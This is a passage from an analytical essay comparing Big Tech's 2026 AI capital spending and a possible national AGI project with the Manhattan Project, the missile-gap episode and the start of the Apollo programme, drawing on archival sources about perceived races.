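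Some writers give the Manhattan Project's cost as 0.3 percent of GDP and others as 0.4 percent because the figures cover different periods. Vaclav Smil's 0.3 percent is the project's entire cost, which he puts at nearly $2 billion, divided by the combined GDP of 1943, 1944 and 1945, so it is in effect a three-year average. Stine's 0.4 percent is for the peak year alone. Chessen and Martell give 0.4 percent a year for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which matches the peaks, but Apollo's average over its fourteen budget years was less than half of that.

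### What the companies are spending

Four companies are now spending far more than this. At the end of October, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were forecasting a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). In January the total had been about $640 billion. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

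The four companies' spending would equal about 2.2 percent of American GDP, more than five times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) equates 0.4 percent of GDP with $122 billion, which implies an economy of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (The Ritz Herald, 2026) reports that GDP in current dollars was growing at 5.6 percent a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the economy would now be worth about $32.6 trillion, the figure used here. A government programme at 0.4 percent of GDP would cost about $130 billion a year, less than Amazon's capital budget.

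But corporate capital spending differs from a state research budget because it pays for buildings and equipment that companies expect to use for years. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. The Manhattan Project also spent heavily on plants, but it built them to produce material for one weapon, whereas the companies will use their data centres to run search engines, advertising systems and other firms' software, as well as to train and run AI models. Some of their spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about two thirds of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter.

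In other respects, capital spending understates what companies put into AI. It leaves out most researchers' salaries, whereas Apollo's $19.4 billion included $1.6 billion for operating crewed flights. Some of the companies' buildings are outside the United States, so the 2.2 percent compares the size of their spending with American output and is not a share of that output.

The money also comes with different conditions. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to earn anything. According to Stine, leaders in Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944, though they knew almost nothing about the project. Technology companies have to persuade investors every quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and paying for investment) fell by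 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four lost about $900 billion in combined market value on 29 October, in the week they reported their results.

Finally, nobody directs the $720–740 billion as a whole. Four competitors are spending it on overlapping projects, so it is not a megaproject in the sense used here, even though it is larger than any of the megaprojects.

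Even so, the figures weaken one of the main reasons to expect state leadership. Governments may have controlled a larger share of expensive technologies because few others could afford them. Companies can currently afford to develop AI, but that could change if investors lose confidence, which could give governments a reason to step in.

### When money would be enough

More money does not always bring a technology closer. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that no amount of government funding in 1932 would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because the science was too immature for anyone to know how to spend the money. By 1942, physicists could divide the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and give each to a different team. Levin and Maas say a problem's "surface area" grows as researchers find more parts they can work on at the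 same time.

They call the last stretch of such a problem a "runway", when the main ideas exist and a massive engineering effort could finish the job within several years. They consider three possibilities for AGI: the field has not reached the runway, it is already on it, or there is no runway because AGI depends on a final idea that more money cannot produce sooner. In 2020 they thought the first was most likely.

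The concept bears on when a race might start. While AGI looks remote, a government gives up little by cooperating with its rivals. Once officials believe they could reach it by spending enough, they are likely to conclude that their rivals could too, and may start a crash programme before they are sure it would work. Levin and Maas therefore expect a sudden change in governments' behaviour. That change would depend on officials' beliefs, which could be wrong. Levin and Maas think the Pentagon's research agency misjudged how close the field was to success when it spent about $100 million a year on an AI programme from 1983 to 1993.

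To help outsiders judge whether the runway has come into view, they suggest looking for several signs:

- researchers can list the remaining problems
- they can estimate how much performance improves with more computing power and data
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches to each obstacle are available
- experiments give quick results
- well-informed companies or governments suddenly start spending much more

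Funding, the last sign, has changed completely since 2020. Levin and Maas took it as evidence that the field was not yet on the runway that no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding. They also estimated that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost about $80 billion a year, effectively beyond the private sector's means. Amazon spent almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

By their own test, companies now seem to believe that money buys progress. It is less clear that they believe it will buy AGI, because they are also building data centres for existing customers. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. The companies' behaviour doesn't show whether a final idea is missing, but the assumption that only a wealthy state could afford the sprint has failed.

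### What a national project could add

Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how much computing power a US government project could assemble. They assumed the government would pool private computing resources and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They put the annual cost at $122 billion for the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion for Apollo's. The Apollo figure is based on NASA's entire budget, however. By Stine's figures, Apollo took about two thirds of that budget in 1966, so an Apollo-sized project would cost closer to the lower amount.

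The first estimate assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, four fifths of it on hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power each year. A 100-day training run could then use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A separate calculation, based on the growth of Nvidia's chip sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 processors and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. If the trend at the time had continued, developers would have reached that scale about two years later.

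The project would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption. Berg and Ho thought the government could get this by building planned power stations sooner or requisitioning supply. They were less sure about other obstacles. For instance, a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and developers usually need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one.

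The companies' spending has already overtaken the financial part of this estimate. Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year. If even half of the four companies' capital spending in 2026 goes on servers and networking equipment, that is about $365 billion, though not all of it will be for AI or in the United States. A government that spent another $122 billion a year would add only about a sixth to the four companies' total capital spending, and might mostly push up the price of chips.

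A government could still make a larger difference by combining the computing resources that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimated that putting all of the country's AI computing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even without extra spending. The government would need the companies' agreement, or legal authority over their chips, more than a budget like the Manhattan Project's.

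## The archives on the atomic bomb, 1939–1949

Historians can compare what American and British officials believed about Germany's atomic research with what the Germans were doing. That makes the atomic bomb an unusually good case for studying why governments accelerate weapons projects. Officials had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1941 and much less reason by the end of 1943, yet the United States spent most of the project's money after that.

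### From fission to the MAUD report

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, and published the result almost at once. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others, and had kept the idea secret because he saw that it might make a bomb possible. In 1939 he asked other physicists to keep quiet too. Enrico Fermi agreed after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and their war office immediately started a secret project.

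Germany had a project when Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a case study by Katja Grace, credits Szilard with correctly predicting the bomb's enormous power and its importance in a war with Germany. The letter's immediate result was a badly run committee, though it is famous as the origin of the Manhattan Project. The American programme spent only about $15 million in its first three years.

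In early 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. A French estimate the year before had been 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls told the British government that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They had no evidence that Germany was building one, but Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord thinks the Germans never considered this design. However, by July 1940 they had worked out that a reactor could make another bomb material, now called plutonium.

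In July 1941 the British MAUD committee reported that an atomic bomb was feasible and estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb eventually cost more than 40 times as much. The underestimate made a German bomb seem much more likely than it was, since any major power could afford $20 million.

Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men lobbied for a larger effort. Roosevelt approved one on 9 October 1941.

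Nobody had learned anything important about Germany in the meantime, and two years of fear of a German bomb had led to very little spending. The change came in 1941, when influential Americans came to believe a bomb could be ready in time for the war. This fits Levin and Maas's idea of a runway, in which governments sprint once they think money will be enough.

### Two decisions in June 1942

Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime science, on 22 June 1942. He argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own, and his conclusion supported a larger budget for his laboratory. In September General Leslie Groves took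 over the project, and it received top priority for supplies. The programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) reports that Germany decided against trying to build a bomb that same June. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, dates the decision to the end of 1942 at the latest. The Germans continued to study reactors on a small scale.

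The Germans had not been far behind. In April 1942 a German experiment produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Ord also points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial capacity for a large programme. Scientists were in shorter supply. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 had emigrated, and several were now working for the Allies.

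The Americans wrongly feared that Germany was ahead, while the Germans thought it very unlikely that anyone could build a bomb during the war. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant mainly to keep the Germans ignorant of the Allied effort, though he found almost nothing published on whether it worked. The secrecy may have mattered a great deal, since Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known how far the Americans had got.

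### Slowing a rival: heavy water

The reactors both sides were building needed a material that slows neutrons. Graphite works, but the Germans mismeasured it, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned to heavy water instead. The world's main source was the Vemork plant in Norway, which they captured in their 1940 invasion. Norwegian commandos wrecked its heavy-water equipment in February 1943, American bombers attacked it in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock in February 1944.

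All three attacks came after Germany had decided against an industrial programme, so they cannot explain that decision. They may, however, have kept Germany from building a working reactor. The last German experiment, in early 1945, came close to a self-sustaining reaction, but Allied troops overran the site within weeks. It is unclear whether enough heavy water ever reached Germany to make plutonium for a bomb.

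The case shows that a state can slow a rival by attacking something scarce that the rival depends on. But Germany depended on heavy water because of its own mistake about graphite, which more measurements could have corrected. Szilard may have helped the mistake persist by persuading Fermi not to publish the American graphite results. However, Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it.

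### How the Allies learned that there was no German bomb

Letters, meeting notes and intelligence reports show how the Allied view of Germany changed.

| Date | Judgement of the German threat |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton warns that Germany could have bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German work is going nowhere and tells the Americans |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't accept this as final |
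| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells members of Congress that the country is probably in a race |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of the same members about the race in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, chief scientist of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the remaining German scientists and materials, which finally satisfies Groves |

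The British had easily followed the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. Groves replied that he could not disregard the danger while there was a real possibility that they were wrong. His caution is understandable given what was at stake, but no evidence short of Germany's defeat could have met his standard. Stimson warned Congress a month after Groves had conceded that a German bomb was unlikely, and congressional leaders gave the War Department its blank cheque that same month.

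Preston (2017) attributes the long uncertainty to the intelligence, which came in fragments from many sources. But the Allies also made little effort to spy on the German programme until late in the war, which Ord finds puzzling given how hard they tried to sabotage it.

Better intelligence sharing might have helped, though perhaps less than some writers suggest. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that the British knew by summer 1942 that Vemork's heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, and never told the Americans. Even if this is true, the information would have shown only that the German work was still experimental, as the American work was at the time.

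The Americans also began work on a radiological weapon because they did not know what Germany had. After Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, some scientists worried that Germany might have done so years earlier and stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 they were studying which substances would work best in an American version. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely. In Armstrong's model, competitors who know less about each other are usually more careful, but in this case ignorance led to dangerous work.

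### Why the work continued

RAND's coordination game implies that the Manhattan Project should have slowed as the German threat faded in 1944, but it did not, and by then the project had other uses.

The war with Japan was the most obvious reason to continue the bomb programme, and it was enough for officials who hoped to avoid an invasion. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if the intended target were Japan. By late 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, seem to have understood that the target would not be Germany.

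The money already spent was another consideration. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, saying in 1945 that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had bought. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, although the quotation comes from Szilard, who opposed dropping it. A similar but sound argument was that the government had paid for most of what it needed by the end of 1944, so anyone who saw a use for the bomb could finish it fairly cheaply. About two thirds of the programme's money went on construction, and just over half of its wartime spending fell in 1944. Because both arguments support the same decision, it is hard to tell how much the bad one contributed.

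Some officials also expected the bomb to give the United States leverage over the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, recalls Groves saying at a Los Alamos dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted that he might not have the exact words, and OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a page from an official American history, quotes a slightly different version. A remark recalled four decades later is not enough to establish the project's purpose. But in 1945 some officials did want to use the bomb to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in controlling Japan, and to strengthen the American position in Europe.

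Rotblat joined the work because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Hitler from using a bomb was to be able to threaten him with one, as he says in a passage quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). When he reached Los Alamos in early 1944, the size of the American effort persuaded him that Germany could not match it. He stayed for most of the year anyway because the Germans might still have found a shortcut, according to his account reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). Groves had used much the same reasoning against the British assessment.

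In November James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave at once and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to OSTI, he was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. When he asked others why they stayed, most of those who had scruples said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

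### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union knew much more about its rivals. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first heard its results. By early 1942 Soviet intelligence had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb.

The Soviet Union had started its own programme in 1939 but gave it low priority after Germany invaded in 1941. It revived the work in response to these reports, but in 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak. Knowing that a rival was rushing to build a bomb was not enough to make the Soviet government do the same while it was fighting for survival.

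Spies contributed more to the physics. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium, which Soviet physicists had wrongly ruled out, and that it would produce plutonium for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, used such material to check his team's results, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, and considered whether the Americans had planted false information in it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

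The bombing of Hiroshima removed any doubt that a huge investment would produce a weapon, and the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately. It also had reason to distrust its allies, because its spies had reported in February 1945 that the United States and Britain were trying to buy up the world's uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while American intelligence had expected it to take about ten years.

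The American programme explains much of the speed of the Soviet bomb effort, but it did not create Soviet interest in a bomb. Soviet research began before the American programme was serious, and the first Soviet atomic espionage, in 1940, targeted Germany. The American programme later supplied much of the design, proved that a bomb would work and gave Stalin a powerful reason to want one quickly. Uranium that Soviet troops captured in Germany also sped up the effort, bringing the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year, according to Kurchatov.

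Belfield goes further and suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb might have arrived a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have found it easier to agree on controls. He presents this as speculation and gives no calculation for the ten-year figure. The delay might have been shorter, because small teams soon found a much cheaper way to separate uranium. Their centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, and the improvements that made them work were fairly minor.

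### Racing an opponent who was not running

Belfield's main argument is that the United States had no serious competitor in its wartime race to build the bomb. Germany decided against a large programme in 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. American scientists believed they were in a race, persuaded their government to sprint, and did much of the work themselves. Because Hitler had no bomb to deter, the main effect of the sprint was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Belfield advises people who are tempted to support a sprint to AGI to first establish with high confidence that a rival is sprinting.

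His description is wrong for 1941. Roosevelt approved the larger effort eight months before the German decision, so American intelligence could not yet have discovered it. Germany had started a secret project before Britain did, and its reactor experiments were about as advanced as the American ones. Even someone who put the chance of a German bomb at 10 percent could have thought the programme worthwhile, because it cost about as much as nine days of the war and a German monopoly might have decided the outcome. The possibility of a later arms race counted against the programme, but was hard to weigh in the middle of a world war.

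Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. His rule would still have stopped them, because nobody in 1941 could have been highly confident about what Germany was doing. A reader of his essay replied that uncertainty about an enemy does not make scepticism the safe assumption. Ord also considers the race reasonable, even though signs of the American work slightly sped up Germany's.

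Belfield's argument is much stronger for the period after 1942. Officials could not have known about the German decision when they put Groves in charge in September 1942, but by the end of 1943 they had an essentially correct British assessment. Someone who had supported the programme only because of Germany should then have asked for a review. Officials might still have chosen to continue because of Japan, but they would have been deciding on a different use for the bomb.

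His advice to find out what a rival is doing is also sound, within limits. If the Americans had learned of the German decision in 1942, some of their scientists might have stopped work. But if the two governments had exchanged accurate information, Germany would have learned that the bomb was feasible and that its enemy was building one.

Belfield says he chose this story as a cautionary tale, so it cannot show how often governments imagine they are in a race. He also acknowledges that governments have underestimated their rivals, as when the Americans estimated that a Soviet bomb was ten years away.

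### How strong the evidence is for each mechanism

The evidence that fear of a rival started the programme is very strong. The fear appears in both documents from the time and later recollections, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But it took the MAUD report to turn that fear into a large budget, and by the end of 1944 the work no longer depended on the fear.

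The evidence also strongly supports scientists' advocacy as a cause of the American programme's expansion, partly because Germany offers a comparison. After the war, Heisenberg recognised that the neutron result of April 1942 had been the time to ask for a much larger programme, but he and his colleagues had not done so. In the United States, Oliphant and Lawrence argued for a larger programme, and the government expanded it. The two countries also differed in wealth and in how the war was going for them, so persuasion was not the only cause. Still, individuals could affect the American programme, since Briggs had delayed it for months just by leaving a report in a safe.

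There is moderate evidence that secrecy prevented the project from correcting course. It limited what scientists could say to one another and to the government more than what they knew. In 1941 Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. The security chief at Los Alamos ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition had to go through Byrnes, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman. Yet many scientists at Los Alamos knew by late 1944 that Germany was no longer the target, and they stayed.

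Momentum is the hardest of the four to isolate. Some scientists wanted to see the test through, which is direct evidence of momentum, but the war with Japan would probably have kept the project going without them. The United States kept making bombs after Japan surrendered, but by then it was worried about the Soviet Union.

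## The archives on the missile gap and the Moon programme

The American missile build-up of the late 1950s and early 1960s is a better test than the Manhattan Project of what fear of a rival does. When the fear of a German bomb faded in 1944, the war with Japan gave the United States another reason to finish its own. During the missile build-up, the country was not fighting a major war, and its officials learned in September 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind.

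### From Sputnik to the Gaither Report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Several weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the public belief in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs, to these two events. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers after a 1955 air show, where the Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the crowd more than once.

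On 7 November 1957 a panel of scientists, executives and former officials gave President Eisenhower a secret report. He had asked the panel mainly about protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but it gave the highest priority to American nuclear forces. The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground. The panel wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of the planned 80. It put the cost of its most urgent measures at $19 billion over five years, and of further measures, including fallout shelters, at $25 billion. The entire defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

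The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but called the next two years critical and said that failing to act at once would be an unacceptable risk. Ernest Lawrence, who had lobbied for a larger atomic programme in 1941, advised the panel. Eisenhower was harder to persuade than Roosevelt had been. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the action he approved in January 1958 called for further reports on defences, retaliatory forces and shelters.

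### The estimates and the actual numbers

The government's forecasts of Soviet strength came in National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the armed services and the State Department tried to agree on a figure and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. The highest forecast was made in December 1957, when the estimators thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In the next year's estimate, they described their quantities as "arbitrarily-selected" (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate*).

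*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), an internal CIA history, gives the later forecasts and the actual number of launchers, which analysts worked out during the 1960s.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agreed estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Agreed estimate, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Air Force, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
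| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

The agreed forecast of the Soviet force for mid-1961, the period analysts considered most dangerous, was 35 to 50 times too high. But the Soviet Union later built a large force. An American estimate reproduced by the Office of the Historian put it at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964. The forecasters of 1960 were therefore wrong mainly about timing, by two to three years.

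Their mistake was understandable, because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, and analysts assumed that it would deploy what it tested. The SS-6 was reliable but huge, and crews could not keep its super-cold fuel in the missile for long. Some time in 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev was hiding a weakness, but his claim gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

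### Who gained from a high estimate

Each service's estimate suited its budget interests. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The CIA's later review says that the agencies shared all their evidence, but Parkinson and Potter show that they did not always do so. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed other agencies on a list of suspected launch sites without giving them the supporting data, and the Air Force colonel who chaired the interagency missile committee had to request the briefing in writing. The committee's experts evaluated about 95 possible locations and confirmed only the known test range.

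Self-interest did not always make an estimate wrong, however, since the Army and Navy made the most accurate ones. The Navy benefited from the supposed gap, though its own analysts did not believe in it. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) reports that Kennedy sped up production of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile on 30 January 1961 and again on 28 March, when he set a target of 464 missiles. Both decisions came before the government corrected its estimates.

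Contractors also stood to gain, since the government began or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union after the Soviet launches of 1957, by Bird and Bird's count in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. But there is little sign here that the companies inflated the intelligence. Experts from Hughes Aircraft, Sylvania and Space Technology Laboratories sat on the panel that advised the CIA on Soviet missiles in August 1959 and helped to bring the forecasts down. The panel had expected the Soviets to carry out another 20 to 30 tests by July, but they had carried out only 15 when it met in August. It concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace rather than running a crash programme.

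Politicians made the most public use of the gap. Senators Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John Kennedy, who all sought the Democratic nomination in 1960, supported the Air Force's criticism of Eisenhower. In January 1960 Johnson chaired a hostile hearing at which the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had to defend lower figures than the government had given a year earlier. Kennedy won so narrowly that almost any issue could have decided the election, and nobody can isolate the effect of this one. He did not need to invent a gap, because the secret forecast on election day still projected that the Soviet Union would have 140–200 launchers by mid-1961.

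### Why the correction took so long

Photographs of part of the Soviet Union could not prove that there were no missiles in the rest. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. He and his colleagues still thought it too risky to treat the lack of evidence as proof that the missiles did not exist.

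American analysts lost their best source on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane whose route would have taken it over Plesetsk, the site of the few operational missiles. In August a Corona satellite returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union from space, but they contained no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. A launch-pad disaster in October later helped analysts work out that the Soviets had moved on to a newer missile. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, but that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

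Better satellite photographs arrived that summer. On 21 September a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, with little growth expected in the months ahead. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the gap, reported the change in the *Washington Post*. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that the United States was far ahead.

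The declassified record does not support the broad claim in The American Prospect (1994) that military planners already knew this when Kennedy took office. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the national estimates, wrote that the government did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The uncertainty was real, although some people exploited it.

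### Ellsberg's account

Daniel Ellsberg, who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, analysed nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s and believed in the missile gap. In an interview with The Real News Network, he recalled hearing in August 1961 that General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, believed the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs. The next month, he said, a colleague showed him a new estimate, which he was not cleared to see, that put the number at four.

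The declassified documents support the main point of Ellsberg's story but not all its details. Four is the correct number for mid-1961, and The New York Review of Books repeats his version. But the estimate of 21 September gave 10 to 25, and Parkinson and Potter write that analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 base until 1962. Ellsberg may have seen a more closely held assessment, or he may have combined what he learned in 1961 with what he learned later. He also remembered the CIA's earlier figure as about 120 and the State Department's as about 160, but the June estimate gave 50–100 as the agreed figure and 75–125 as the State Department's. He correctly remembered the Army and Navy's figure as "a few".

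Ellsberg's interpretation is more open to dispute. He argues that a government bent on conquest would have built a first-strike force when it had the chance, so his work at RAND had rested on a false assumption. The Soviet Union's four intercontinental missiles show that it had no crash programme to build such a force by 1961. They are weaker evidence for his belief that it would very likely have agreed to keep its force small. Soviet leaders also had a technical reason to wait, since a better missile was on the way, and they deployed it in large numbers once it was ready.

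### Why the build-up continued

If the US government was building missiles only because it feared a Soviet lead, the new estimates of September 1961 should have led it to reconsider. Ellsberg says that an interagency group studied what the estimates meant but that, according to its rapporteur Raymond Garthoff, it considered only whether the planned American forces were adequate, not whether they were too large. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, Kennedy's adviser Carl Kaysen did argue that planners had based the missile force on an exaggerated estimate and that its size might provoke a Soviet build-up. He had little effect, and in November officials set the number of ICBMs at 1,200.

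The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main ICBM. According to Ellsberg, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought about 400 would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union but expected Congress to revolt if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also recalls one of Kennedy's economic consultants recommending the Minuteman programme as a way to increase government spending in a recession. These are the recollections of one man who had become a fierce critic of the policy, but the Air Force's demands are well attested. Gresham also links the Air Force's Strategic Air Command to a figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

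The correction probably had some effect. As Ellsberg says, it was hard to argue for 10,000 missiles when the Soviet Union had four, and Bird and Bird say the new estimate provided a fresh basis for planning weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. It seems to have weakened the case for the largest force, but the government did not give up a very large one. That is not what RAND's coordination game predicts, although officials could reasonably say they were preparing for the missiles they expected the Soviets to build next.

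### Choosing a race that could be won

The Moon programme began with a public humiliation and had little to do with military use of the Moon. In December 1960 the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space, which advised Eisenhower, called international politics the strongest reason for the American space effort, because the country had to display its technology to keep its leadership. The panel thought that science alone could not justify sending people into space, and it estimated that a Moon landing would cost an extra $26–38 billion. According to a NASA history reproduced by The Black Vault, Eisenhower responded that he "couldn't care less" whether anyone ever reached the Moon.

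Kennedy was not eager at first either. In March 1961 he turned down a much larger space programme and approved only a modest increase for bigger rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy considered a lunar landing again but put off the decision because it might cost more than $20 billion. The following week, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and were quickly defeated. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* recounts that during the invasion Kennedy called in Johnson, now his vice president, to discuss how to catch up in space.

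On 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked in *Memorandum for Vice President* whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". He had not yet settled on the Moon and was looking for a contest that suited the United States.

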